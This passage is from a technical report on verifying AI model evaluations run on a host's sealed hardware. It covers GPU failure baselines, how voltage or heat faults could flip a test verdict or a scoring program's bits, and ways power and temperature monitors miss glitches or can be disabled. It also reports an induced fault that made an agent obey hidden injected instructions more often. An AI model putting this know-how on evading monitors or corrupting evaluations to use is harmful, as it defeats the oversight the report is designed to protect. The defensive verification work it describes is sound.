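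The GPUs' own health readings did not reveal the defects. Clock speeds, thermal limits and memory error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state, and at least six showed sudden jumps in the model's error at different points. At first, the engineers could not tell whether software or hardware was the cause. A visiting party would have the same difficulty, and would also have to consider whether the host was responsible.

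Inspecting the GPUs once at the start is not enough either. In Zheng and colleagues' study, only a quarter of the defects appeared during testing before use, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer suspected that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. A cluster that both sides use for years would therefore need repeated tests, even if it started with no defective GPUs.

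### Failures of H100 and A100 GPUs

Far more often, a GPU reports an error or stops working. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) compared two generations of NVIDIA GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, using records for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 of the newer H100s over 146 days.

On average, an H100 had a memory error that its memory protection could not correct once every 88,768 hours (about ten years), compared with once every 283,271 hours (about 32 years) for an A100. Most of the gap is explained by memory size, since an H100 in Delta has 96 gigabytes and an A100 has 40. Other parts of the H100 had improved. A small co-processor that manages the GPU caused 3,857 errors on the A100s and only three on the H100s. These H100s were a version that packages the GPU closely with a main processor, so ordinary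 H100 servers may behave differently.

Few of these errors led to a replacement. The supercomputer's staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. Most other errors needed at most a reset or a restart, though one such memory error led to 19 hours of downtime. The A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time and the H100 servers 99.3%.

Two parties could count very different numbers of failures in the same log if they defined failure differently. Cui and colleagues recorded 1,821 critical errors on the H100s, but 1,737 of them were memory-access errors, which a bug in a user's program can also cause. Only 24 were memory errors that the hardware could not correct.

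### Expected errors and repairs in a test cluster

Suppose the two states run their tests for 30 days on 64 servers, each with eight GPUs and two main processors. The 512 GPUs run for a total of 15,360 GPU-days, or 368,640 GPU-hours. The expected number of events is the rate in a published record, per GPU-day or GPU-hour, multiplied by the matching total. ByteDance's rate for silent corruption is 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, which gives 18 / 35,000,000 × 368,640, or about 0.19 incidents.

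According to 3dtested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. GPU faults caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72.

| Event | Fleet | Recorded | Expected in the test cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident of silent corruption | ByteDance | 18 in 1.46 million GPU-days | 0.19 |
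| GPU found to be silently faulty | ByteDance | 13 in 1.46 million GPU-days | 0.14 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | Delta, A100 | 34 in 400,960 GPU-days | 1.3 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | Delta, H100 | 24 in 88,768 GPU-days | 4.2 |
| Interruption from a GPU or its memory | Meta | 220 in 884,736 GPU-days | 3.8 |
| GPU replaced | Delta, A100 | 4 in 400,960 GPU-days | 0.15 |
| GPU replaced | Delta, H100 | 2 in 88,768 GPU-days | 0.35 |

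The chance that the cluster has at least one silently faulty GPU in a given month is about 13%, or one month in eight. Meta's experience suggests a similar rate. According to Zheng and colleagues, Meta attributed about 1.4% of its hardware failures to silent corruption in GPUs. That is roughly six events, equivalent to 0.10 events a month in the test cluster. Both figures are probably too low, because some silent errors go unnoticed. ByteDance had also screened its GPUs beforehand, so an unscreened cluster would have a higher rate.

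The cluster's 128 main processors add little risk. At Alibaba's overall rate, the expected number of defective ones is 128 × 3.61 / 10,000, or 0.046. If six in 27 of those respond to heat, there is about a 1% chance that the cluster contains one the host could affect by warming the room, unless the host had planted a defective processor. Published GPU studies do not include a similar measurement of errors against temperature.

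Replacements at Delta's rates, plus GPUs found to be silently faulty, would mean 0.3 to 0.5 GPU repairs a month, or one every two to three and a half months. If a technician opened a case after every interruption, there would be about four visits a month for GPUs alone. Most interruptions don't need a visit, since Meta's staff had to intervene significantly in only three incidents and automation handled the rest. These figures exclude repairs to fans, disks, cables and power supplies.

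The estimates for replacements are rough because they rest on few cases. Only two H100s were replaced, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to three and a half times the recorded rate. One site's record may also be a poor guide to another's. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared three supercomputers with A100s in *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors* and found both similarities and differences in their memory errors.

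### What the baseline means for spotting sabotage

A dishonest host could hide a few extra failures among the natural ones. Suppose the visiting party investigates if GPUs interrupt the tests ten or more times in a month. If natural interruptions occur independently and average 3.8 a month, an honest host would reach ten in about 0.6% of months, and a host that caused three extra interruptions a month would reach ten in only 9%. Three well-timed interruptions could be enough to change a result if the rules allow restarts. Ordinary downtime could also hide sabotage. If the 64 servers were available 99.3% of the time, they would lose about 13 server-days in the month without any sabotage.

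Silent errors are rarer, so the visiting party can learn more from each one. One faulty GPU in a month is unremarkable, but at ByteDance's rate, two different ones would occur by chance in less than 1% of months. If several GPUs made errors at the same moment, a shared cause such as power or cooling would be more likely than separate defects, though a software bug or a bad batch of chips could also be responsible.

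The two sides could measure the cluster's failure rate in a trial month instead of relying on published rates from other fleets. But the host would still control power and cooling during the trial, and could cause extra failures to make a high rate look normal. The two sides could therefore check the trial against published rates, since a cluster with 15 GPU interruptions in its first month would need an explanation before the real tests began.

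In a small test, the host would find it much harder to pass off deliberate faults as ordinary failures. A three-day test on one eight-GPU server amounts to 24 GPU-days. Over that time, we would expect 0.006 interruptions from the GPUs at Meta's rate and 0.0003 silent incidents at ByteDance's rate. A single failure would be unusual enough to investigate, but the count alone wouldn't show whether it was deliberate.

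## What faults do to an AI model and its test score

A wrong number inside a model may leave its answer unchanged, and a wrong answer may leave the verdict unchanged. The size of the fault a host needs to change the verdict therefore depends on how close the score is to the pass mark and where the fault lands. An arithmetic error usually affects only the answer in progress, while an error in a stored weight affects every answer until someone reloads the model. An error in the scoring program can reverse the verdict even if the model made no mistakes.

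### How many answers must change

Suppose a model needs 800 right answers to pass a reliability test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. If it would normally get 805 right, a host that could choose which answers to corrupt would need only six successful faults to make it fail.

Random faults are slightly less efficient because some of them help the model. If a fault makes the model switch to one of the other three options at random, it always spoils a right answer, but it also corrects a wrong one a third of the time. If faults change a share f of all answers, the average loss is

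805f − 195f/3 = 740f

This equals six when f is 0.81%, or about eight changed answers in 1,000. At that rate, the model fails slightly more than half the time. To make it fail 95% of the time, the host would have to change about 1.5% of the answers.

| Right answers without faults | Answers the model must lose to fail | Share of answers that random faults must change, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 801 | 2 | 0.27% |
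| 805 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 820 | 21 | 2.8% |
| 850 | 51 | 6.4% |

Even without faults, a score this close to the pass mark could fall on either side of it by chance. A model that averages 80.5% would typically get about 13 more or fewer than 805 answers right on a fresh set of 1,000 similar questions. The two sides could agree to retest any model that scores between 770 and 830. The host would then have to change about 8% of the answers to turn a clear pass into a clear fail.

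A random error can also ruin a model's attempt at a task, but will hardly ever turn a failed attempt into a success. Suppose a test for dangerous skills consists of 1,000 hacking tasks, and a model passes if it solves fewer than 200. If the host's own model would solve 205, errors that ruin 2.9% of its attempts would let it pass. But random errors won't make the visiting party's model fail if it would otherwise solve 195.

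### Random errors in the arithmetic

How much a wrong bit matters depends on its place in the number. AI models mostly use floating point, a binary form of scientific notation in which some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent that sets the scale. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flip in the highest exponent bit that turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the last digit of the same number would change it by less than one part in ten million.

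On a real GPU, low voltage mostly caused small errors. In August 2026, Omidi and colleagues reported running an RTX 3090, a consumer card, at the lowest voltage at which it stayed stable. This was 0.837 V or 0.806 V, depending on the AI model it was running, down from 1.031 V, with the clock kept at 1,980 MHz. They also repeated a multiplication of two arrays a billion times and compared the results bit by bit with those at normal voltage. Nearly all the flipped bits were low-value ones, and a trained model's accuracy barely changed.

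This seems to contradict *GAVINA*, the model mentioned earlier, in which most undervolting errors fall in the high-value bits. The difference probably arises because *GAVINA* models whole-number sums, whereas in floating point a separate, simpler circuit handles the exponent and is less likely to finish late.

The RTX 3090 result is only partly reassuring for a visiting party. The models were small image classifiers that used 32-bit numbers. Large language models mostly use formats with 16 bits or fewer, which have fewer digits where an error is harmless. The researchers also kept the voltage steady at a level the card could tolerate, whereas an attacker might briefly lower it further.

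The evidence for language models comes from simulation. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per answer in three models with 4 to 9 billion weights, on 13 standard tests. Averaged over the models, this lowered scores by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning tests and 5.01 points on tests of mathematics and programming. On multiple-choice tests, faults mattered if they occurred while the model was processing the question or generating its first word, which contained the answer. Later faults had almost no effect. In one mathematics problem, faults at most steps were harmless, but faults at two steps lowered the success rate by up to 10%.

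These figures give a rough error rate for the pass-mark example. If one flip in every answer lowers the score by 4.25 points, then 1,000 flips spoil about 42 answers, and about 140 flips spoil six. At ten billion multiplications per word, the model performs ten trillion multiplications to choose the first words of its 1,000 answers. One harmful error per 70 billion multiplications would therefore be enough to spoil six answers. The undervolted Intel processor described earlier made one error per billion, which is 70 times that rate. However, Huang and colleagues flipped bits in finished sums, while an error in one multiplication affects only a small part of a sum. If the errors also fall mostly in low-value digits, as on the RTX 3090, even one per billion may change no answers.

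A host that raises the error rate to make up for this is likely to crash the program. Chai and colleagues injected faults into individual instructions on an NVIDIA A100 while it ran six small language models. A single fault disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, mostly by stopping the program with an error. Eight faults disturbed 85.6%, and crashes increased much faster than wrong outputs. Many crashes came from corrupted memory addresses, so studies that alter only a model's numbers would miss them.

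### Aimed faults

Aiming the faults makes a large difference. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Lightning*, attacked four image classifiers on three consumer GPUs from NVIDIA. They chose combinations of voltage and clock speed that left the GPU too little time to finish its calculations, and applied them briefly while it classified an image. Before each attack, they searched the model for the values that would increase its error most if corrupted. They then adjusted the timing automatically until the faults hit those values, using up to ten faults per image.

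The table gives the results on one of the GPUs, a GTX 1650.

| Model and images | Normal accuracy | Loss from random faults | Loss from aimed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.2 points | 78.3 points |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 1.9 points | 72.4 points |
| ResNet-18, small colour photographs | 97.6% | 3.5 points | 66.5 points |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 6.8 points | 72.7 points |

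Aimed faults lowered the test score by an average of 67.7 points across all three GPUs. The drop was still 61.3 points when the researchers chose the targets in advance, without knowing the image. They also tried to make LeNet-5 mistake one digit for another digit of their choice, and succeeded 67.9% of the time.

The search uses the model's weights. A host whose own model is under test has those weights and could look for targets months ahead, even without knowing the questions. It would not have the weights of the visiting party's encrypted model. Timing the fault would also be harder with a language model, because it runs through all its layers again for each word.

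Lightning needed software control of the GPU's voltage and clock, which a host working from the switchroom does not have. Qiu and colleagues imitated a secure cloud with containers (isolated software environments) on ordinary computers, before NVIDIA's GPUs had a confidential mode. Their results therefore show what precise faults can do to a small model, but not that a host could cause them in a sealed AI server.

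### Errors in stored weights

A wrong weight does more damage to long answers than a brief arithmetic error, because the model uses that weight again for every word. On a programming test, Huang and colleagues measured average scores of 42.4% without faults, 40.2% with a brief arithmetic error while the model read the question, and 38.2% with a wrong weight. Models that use only some of their weights for each word, as many large ones do, were less sensitive to wrong weights because the faulty weight was often not in use.

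Tests of dangerous skills often let the model work as an agent, which takes actions, sees the results and tries again. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared 6,814 agent runs with and without a fault. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits of one random weight and left the error in place. On a test of smart-home commands, the share of correct responses fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. This drop of 42 correct answers per 1,000 is seven times the drop the host needs in the pass-mark example.

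Some agents noticed that an action had failed and corrected it. With two of the three models, the agent still finished the task in about a quarter of the cases where it issued a malformed command. It never recovered when the model repeated a single word fragment until it reached its output limit. Other faults were harder to spot because the agent wrote fluently and issued a valid command containing a wrong number.

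The effect on safety tests varied. In scenarios that tempt a model to harm the people it works for, one model's rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2%, while the rates of two others fell slightly. Rubey and colleagues caution that separating such changes from ordinary variation between runs would require more rigorous statistics. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found that physical faults can change the safety behaviour of small models on edge devices, such as the computers inside robots.

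One selected fault did far more than the average one. Rubey and colleagues repeated the whole test with a fault that had made an agent obey instructions hidden in the text it was reading. The hidden instructions succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and on one group of tasks 92% instead of 57%. The agent's ordinary performance did not suffer, so a check of its general ability would have missed the change.

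A host that owned the model could search for such a fault in software. If the fault appeared only after the server had loaded and checked the model, the model's hash would still be correct, so the visiting party would believe it was testing the model that the host planned to release. But the host would have to flip particular bits among many billions, and none of the voltage or heating experiments achieved that on a server. To escape the server's memory checks, the weight would also have to change before the memory computed its check bits, for example during loading.

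### Why a simulated bit flip can mislead

Most studies of faults in language models flip bits in software, because this is quick and repeatable. For example, *ReaLM* (2025) represents timing errors as random bit flips. Real faults differ from random flips, so these simulations can overstate or understate the damage.

Low voltage may rarely affect the highest exponent bit, but a random flip in a 16-bit number hits it one time in 16. When Huang and colleagues always flipped that bit in one model, its score on a test of yes-or-no questions fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. A sixteenth of that loss is 1.3 points, about the same as the average loss from random flips at that stage of the answer. Almost all the simulated damage could therefore come from that bit.

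Simulations can also leave out the worst faults. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. About half of the 600 million corrupted values had turned into zero. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors, and the exponent bits flipped least often. Defects in the circuits that assign work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, which a model is unlikely to tolerate as easily as one wrong digit.

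Tung and colleagues studied bits stuck at 0 or 1, so their percentages may not apply to a brief drop in voltage. Errors from late signals also depend on the numbers being processed, and in *GAVINA* an error in one bit made errors in neighbouring bits more likely. Researchers seem not to have published any experiment in which they lowered the voltage of a data-centre GPU while a large language model took a test on it. Two parties planning a sealed test could run such an experiment on a spare server.

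### Faults during training

Testers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it briefly on new material, to find out what skills somebody else could give it. A fault during this training can cause errors that become part of the model and remain after the hardware is working normally again.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 defective computers, which had failed a cloud company's checks, with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Healthy computers gave exactly the same results as each other, so any difference within a pair came from the defects. Training corrects a model's weights at each step, and in the worst case the defects changed that correction by 5.1%. The models' training error looked the same on faulty and healthy computers, but their weights gradually diverged.

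Fine-tuning also usually survived the faults. On a reading test, a model fine-tuned on healthy hardware scored 90.8%, and most models fine-tuned on faulty computers scored about the same. One scored zero because its training error had jumped shortly before fine-tuning ended.

Models with similar scores could also give different answers to many questions. On a mathematics test, the healthy computer's model scored 37.2% and one faulty computer's model scored 34.5%, but their answers differed on 42% of the questions. Training on healthy hardware with the data in a different order changed 57% of the answers and raised the score to 38.8%. A visiting party could not tell from a drop of two or three points whether the hardware was faulty, although such a drop would reverse the verdict in the pass-mark example.

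Most training runs also tolerated faults in a larger set of simulations. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) took error patterns from a detailed simulation of NVIDIA's H100 and applied them to one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of the runs produced a model about as good as normal. Faults in up to 1% of training steps had no clear effect on the models' ability to predict text, but faults in 5% or more could. Some models that looked normal by that measure still did worse on later language tests.

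Undervolting can also change one property of a model without changing its main test score. The image classifiers that Omidi and colleagues trained at low voltage reached full accuracy, but were harder to fool with deliberately altered images than those trained at normal voltage. The researchers welcomed this as a defence that needs few resources. A visiting party therefore cannot treat a normal accuracy score as proof that the training ran on undisturbed hardware.

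### Errors in the program that scores the answers

The scoring program compares each answer with the correct one and adds up the matches. It does far less work than the model, so a random fault is unlikely to hit it, but it tolerates errors much less well. A computer stores a score of 805 as the binary number 1100100101. Flipping the third bit from the left gives 933, flipping the first gives 293, and flipping the fifth gives 773, a believable failing score. Flipping the fifth bit of a failing score of 795 could turn it into 827. A fault in the scoring program can therefore make a weak model pass, which random errors in the model itself will hardly ever do.

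No published experiment seems to have attacked a scoring program. The closest demonstration is the clock attack on a phone described earlier, in which a fault made a signature check accept a program it should have rejected. Chai and colleagues also found that 11% of the silent errors they examined made the GPU read or write at the wrong memory address. If a similar error made a scorer read the answer key one place too far along, it would compare each answer with the correct answer to the next question. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, a model that answered every question correctly would then score about 250.

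Long written answers often need a second AI model to grade them. The grader's weights can have the same kinds of errors as those of the model under test, and one persistent error could make it grade every answer too strictly or too leniently.

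## Independent monitoring of power and temperature by both parties

A test score rarely shows whether a fault has changed it, so the two sides would want to measure the servers' voltage and temperature while the test runs. The host's meters already take some of these measurements, but the visiting party has no reason to trust the readings. It needs a sensor that is close enough to the processor to register a disturbance, fast enough to catch it, and outside the host's control. It is hard to meet all three requirements with one sensor.

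### Four places for a sensor

The immediate cause of most faults is a signal that arrives late. A sensor on the chip can detect this if it makes a comparison on every clock cycle. The host cannot reach the sensor while the seals are intact, but the visiting party has to trust the chip's maker and whoever set the alarm threshold.

A sensor at the output of the voltage regulator measures the voltage the chip receives. It would detect PMFault, an attack that used the management controller to make the regulator supply the wrong voltage. Regulators often report their own output, but a host that had taken over the controller could presumably falsify that reading as well as change the voltage, so the sensor needs its own wiring.

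A sensor at the inlet of the sealed rack can record power interruptions, voltage sags and coolant temperature. It cannot detect what the voltage regulator does further inside, but it can show whether the host delivered the electricity and cooling it promised, so an honest host would want one too.

Meters in the building record grid faults, breaker operations and changes to the cooling, but the host owns them and could falsify their readings. Hussain, McDaniel and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers*, list data centre operators among the parties that might supply false energy figures, and mention comparing an operator's figures with those of its users and the electricity company. The visiting party could make a similar comparison if the host blamed the grid for an interruption.

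| Place | What a sensor there can detect | Readings needed | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Late signals; voltage dips lasting nanoseconds | One per clock tick | The chip's maker, or anyone who can change the threshold |
| Regulator output | A wrong voltage, whether from the management controller or a device on the board | About 10 million a second for a dip of one microsecond | The sensor's owner; the host, if the reading passes through the management controller |
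| Rack inlet | Gaps and sags; warm or cold coolant | About 10,000 a second for electricity, one a second for temperature | The sensor's owner; the host, if any of the wiring is outside the seals |
| Building | Grid faults, switching, cooling settings | About 10,000 a second for sags, one a minute for room temperature | The host |

How often electricity must be measured depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Measuring at the power inlet 10,000 times a second gives 200 readings during a 20 ms power interruption, roughly the longest a fully loaded server survives. Temperature can be measured far less often, because even a graphics processor with no cooling warms by only about 2°C a second.

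### Why one reading a second is too slow

Suppose a chip's supply drops from 1.0 V to 0.8 V for one microsecond, which is long enough to cause a wrong result. A meter that takes one instantaneous reading per second has a one-in-a-million chance of detecting the dip. If the host caused one dip an hour for three days, the meter would have about a 0.007% chance of detecting any of the 72 dips.

A meter that averages over the whole second also misses the dip. A drop of 0.2 V for one microsecond lowers the average by 0.2 microvolts, which is 1/5,000 of the smallest step on a millivolt display. Even 1,000 such dips every second would lower the average by only 0.2 millivolts.

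Taking ten readings during the dip requires one every 100 nanoseconds, or 10 million a second. At two bytes per reading, a three-day test would produce about 5.2 terabytes for each measuring point. A comparator would need far less storage. This circuit continuously compares the voltage with a fixed limit and sets a one-bit flag if the voltage crosses it, however briefly. The flag does not show how deep the dip was or how long it lasted.

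### How on-chip detectors work

Many on-chip detectors measure timing instead of voltage. On each clock tick, the detector sends a signal down a chain of gates that is about as slow as the longest path in the circuit it protects. If the signal has not arrived by the next tick, the detector raises an alarm. One detector can therefore detect both low voltage and a fast clock.

*Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (Nemiroff and Tokunaga, 2022) describes Intel's version of the detector, which Intel originally designed to deal with ageing chips. Because chips vary, Intel measures the delay in each one at normal voltage, calculates what it would be at the voltage where the circuits start to fail, and permanently stores the resulting setting in the chip. In the first round of tests, the setting was too cautious and the detector missed some glitches. After Intel changed the calibration,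 the detector caught attacks at every glitch length tested and gave no false alarms. Intel then hired Riscure, a security laboratory, to attack the chips with voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitches, and Riscure got no successful glitch past the detector.

The detector protects only Intel's management engine, a separate low-power processor in the chipset, and an alarm resets only that engine. It does not protect the main processor, where an enclave would run. The detector also misses an attack that raises the voltage and the clock speed together, because the faster gates keep up with the faster clock. A detector of late signals would probably also miss the high voltage that destroyed processors in the PMFault study. A sensor at the regulator therefore needs an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one. The upper limit is also needed because, according to Liu and colleagues, a brief rise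 in voltage can start an oscillation that takes the supply below normal.

### How many attacks they miss

A detector can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Askeland, Nikova and Nikov, in *Who Watches the Watchers*, looked for missed faults in three published designs, one of them equivalent to Intel's. They built the detectors on a programmable chip and found four kinds of clock glitch that caused faults without an alarm, though not every kind worked on every design. The detector is itself a timed circuit, so a disturbance can upset it along with the circuit it protects. The researchers controlled the clock directly, which a host outside a sealed case could not easily do.

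Whether a monitor catches a fault depends heavily on its sensitivity. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a test chip whose monitors accept a clock pulse if its length falls within an adjustable tolerance. The researchers tested twelve types of clock glitch, 100 times each at every setting. With a tolerance of 400 picoseconds or less, a pair of monitors caught all twelve types. At 500 picoseconds or more, eight of the types were indistinguishable from the clock's normal variation. The monitor also caught a 120-millivolt dip lasting nine nanoseconds. A sensor at the regulator that took 10 million readings a second would have only a 9% chance of taking one during such a dip.

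The same monitor continually adjusts to slow changes so that it doesn't give false alarms as the weather changes or the chip ages. It raised an alarm when He and colleagues heated the chip at 1,200°C a minute or cooled it at 600°C a minute, but not when the temperature rose from −40°C to 125°C at 2°C a minute. A host could therefore warm a room by 10°C in five minutes without setting it off. The monitor might also adjust to a voltage that falls slowly enough, although they did not test this. An ordinary thermometer and voltmeter with fixed limits would catch both changes.

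The most detailed public figures on missed attacks concern the RP2350, a small, inexpensive processor sold by Raspberry Pi. It has four glitch detectors with four levels of sensitivity. *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025), by the security firm IOActive, reports how often a voltage glitch disrupted a simple program without triggering any detector. At the two lowest levels, the detectors caught nothing. At the third, nearly 7% of attempts succeeded unnoticed, and at the highest, about one in 625,000 did. IOActive's equipment made about 30 attempts a second, so an unnoticed success at the highest level took just under six hours on average.

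Over the six hours, the attacker would set off many alarms. If only one attempt in 100 triggered a detector, 625,000 attempts would produce 6,250 alarms. A visiting party that receives every alarm could stop the test after the first few. IOActive also worked under ideal conditions, with a program that constantly repeated the vulnerable step, and estimated that a real attack might take months.

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company lowered its estimate of how well the detectors work after offering a prize for breaking the chip, and that voltage glitches escape them often enough to make attacks feasible with some effort. One prizewinner glitched a supply pin that the detectors do not monitor. Another used a laser, and a team hired by the company used electromagnetic pulses, both of which affect too small an area to disturb the detectors. Later revisions of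 the chip fixed four of the five weaknesses found, according to slides published by USENIX (2025). Laser and pulse attacks require an open case, so the attack on the unmonitored pin is more relevant to a sealed server. An AI server has many supply voltages, and a detector on one provides little information about the others.

False alarms would matter more in a large cluster. If each of the 512 GPUs in the earlier example had ten detectors, and each detector gave one false alarm every 100,000 hours, the cluster would have about 37 false alarms in a 30-day month. Intel's tests recorded none, but they covered only a sample of chips for a limited time. Nobody seems to have published comparable tests for a data-centre GPU, so the two sides would have to measure the rate themselves on spare hardware.

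### When the host heats or powers the sensor

A sensor can fail for the same reasons as the processor it protects. Many voltage sensors report the supply as a fraction of a reference voltage, so a 1.0 V supply and a 2.0 V reference give 0.5. If both voltages come from the same source and fall by 20%, the sensor compares 0.8 V with 1.6 V, still gets 0.5, and reports a normal voltage during the attack. To avoid this, the sensor needs its own battery and a reference that does not depend on the host's electricity.

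Heat and high voltage also age sensors. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) kept a programmable chip at 85°C and 20% above its normal voltage for 535 hours, with periodic readings at 25°C. The output of one timing sensor fell by 44%, while another type drifted by 2.6%. The chip's built-in thermometer read 6°C higher after 14 hours of stress. By 36 hours it was returning −273.15°C, absolute zero, and no alarm had sounded. A high-temperature alarm would not be triggered by this impossibly low reading.

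A host that had owned the servers for months could age the sensors like this before the inspection. But 78% of the first sensor's drift happened in the first 100 hours, so if the two sides aged a new sensor for that long before calibrating it, its output would fall by only about another 15% over the remaining 435 hours. They would still need to recalibrate it occasionally. Cetin and colleagues recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed bounds, because an attacker could otherwise shift the accepted range a little at a time.

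Extreme cold can disable sensors without destroying the secrets they protect. In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) cooled several chips with liquid nitrogen. The clocks and voltage sensors failed, but the chips kept their data. On one chip, the temperature reading stopped changing while the cooling continued, so the reading still looked plausible. In a second attack, they cooled a chip only moderately, to slow its clock detector, and then cut the voltage sharply, and the detector did not respond. This second attack required touching the circuit board and removing nearly all the capacitors that steady the chip's power supply, so a sound seal would prevent it.

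Dana and colleagues note that a low-temperature alarm is hard to set for equipment that may have to work in the Arctic. Setting one for a server room is easier, because no honest host runs a server room below freezing. The two parties could set the alarm at 5°C and expect no false alarms from the weather. The researchers also built a sensor that heats itself to stay within its normal range, but it needs extra power and circuitry.

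Detection may also come too late to help. Cetin and colleagues distinguish between detecting a disturbance, raising the alarm and completing the response. In *Chypnosis* (2025), a rapid drop in voltage disabled the circuits that should have responded to the alarm. A late or failed response matters most for secrets, which the chip has to erase before an attacker reads them. For a test score, the alarm only has to be saved in a record that survives, since the two parties can recheck the affected answers later.

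### What FIPS 140-3 and ISO/IEC 19790 require

Government standards already cover voltage and temperature for devices that hold cryptographic keys. FIPS 140-3, the US standard since 2019, takes its technical requirements largely from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and defines four security levels. Levels 1 and 2 have no requirement for conditions outside the normal range. At Level 3, the manufacturer can choose between environmental failure protection and environmental failure testing, while Level 4 requires the protection.

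With environmental failure protection, the device continuously measures its own voltage and temperature. If either leaves the normal range, the device must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected secrets. In environmental failure testing, a laboratory gradually takes a sample device's voltage or temperature beyond the normal range until the device shuts down, fails or erases its secrets, and checks that its security holds throughout. This testing doesn't require any sensors in the device.

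Suppose a host heats a device to 70°C when it is rated for up to 40°C. If the device has protection, it detects that it has passed its limit and stops or erases its keys. If it has only been tested, it may keep running, and the owner relies on a laboratory's finding that an identical device fails safely. That finding does not show whether the device calculates correctly at 70°C, and the device keeps no record of the heating.

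Neither requirement is aimed at a dip lasting a few nanoseconds. The tests change the voltage gradually, so a sensor could meet the requirement for protection but be too slow to detect a glitch. Level 4 separately requires protection against induced faults and documentation of the manufacturer's methods. A visiting party should ask for that documentation and not rely on the certificate alone.

Also, the standards apply to cryptographic modules, not AI servers. In *Part II* of a study of sealed hardware for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They suggest that similar technology might work for AI chips if designers can adapt it to the chips' shape and heat. In the meantime, the visiting party could keep its keys in a certified module and run the model on ordinary GPUs. This would protect the keys in the module,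 but not the GPUs' arithmetic or the keys that the servers must hold.

Automatic shutdown also makes it easier for the host to stop a test by warming the coolant. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* (2025), a guide for chip designers, warns that an attacker may set off sensors to deny service. The two sides could set two limits. Crossing the first would only add an entry to the record, and crossing the second, where secrets are at risk, would shut the server down.

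### A sensor for each party

Each party could install its own power and temperature sensors at the same points, so neither would have to trust the other's readings. No published trial seems to have tested this arrangement on AI servers, so the details here are inferences from the failures above.

Both parties' sensors would measure voltage at one shared connection inside the seals, so that if their readings disagreed, the cause could not be a real difference in voltage between two places. Anything wired to a chip's supply could also disturb it, so each sensor should connect through a simple component that lets it measure the voltage but not drive it. Each party would build several copies of its sensor, and the other party would pick some to take apart and others to install.

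Before the servers are sealed, and again after the run, both parties would apply known voltages and temperatures to both sensors, each using its own reference instruments. A rigged sensor might read correctly only during calibration. Hussain and colleagues recall that Volkswagen put software in about 11 million cars that misled regulators during emissions tests. A source inside the seals should therefore also send the sensors small test pulses at unannounced times during the run.

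Every minute, each sensor would sign a hash of its latest readings together with the previous hash, and send the result to both parties. Nobody could then change or remove a minute's readings without breaking the chain of hashes. The sensors' clocks would also have to agree, because a clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, too much to match two records of a microsecond power dip. A timing pulse shared by both sensors would solve this, provided it also came from inside the seals.

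A battery would keep the sensors running if the host cut the power. A sensor that draws half a watt needs 36 watt-hours for three days, less than many laptop batteries hold. Petrie and Aarne suggest that sealed devices send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that a missing signal lead to an investigation. The signal should include a counter and a self-test result, so that a sensor with a frozen reading could not keep sending "all OK".

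The two sensors will never agree exactly. If each is accurate to within 0.5%, their readings of an 800 V supply could differ by up to 8 V even when both are working correctly. The parties could treat any larger difference, or an alarm from only one sensor, as a disagreement.

If the two parties' sensors disagree, the parties could treat that period as unmonitored, whichever sensor was right, and recheck the answers from it. Cancelling the test would let either party escape a bad result by tampering with its own sensor. The parties would also replace both sensors with sealed spares and examine the originals together. A party whose sensors failed repeatedly would have to explain why before the next test.

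### When the record reveals the workload

The main objection to all this monitoring is that a power record detailed enough to show a glitch can also show what the processor was doing. The processor's power use changes with every operation, and the supply voltage changes slightly in response. *SideLine* (2020) explains that timing sensors on a chip track these changes. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) cites researchers who used such sensors to record a chip's power use for side-channel attacks, which try to work out secrets from physical measurements. A sensor used to detect glitches is therefore much the same device as one used in these attacks.

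If a language model takes 20 ms to produce a word, a sensor that takes 10 million readings a second records 200,000 readings per word. An inlet meter that takes 10,000 readings a second records 200. A meter that averages over a second gives one reading for every 50 words. Petrie and Aarne want to check what AI chips are doing, so they consider it useful that power readings can identify types of work. In a sealed test, such readings could also help the host study the visiting party's model, or the visiting party study the host's.

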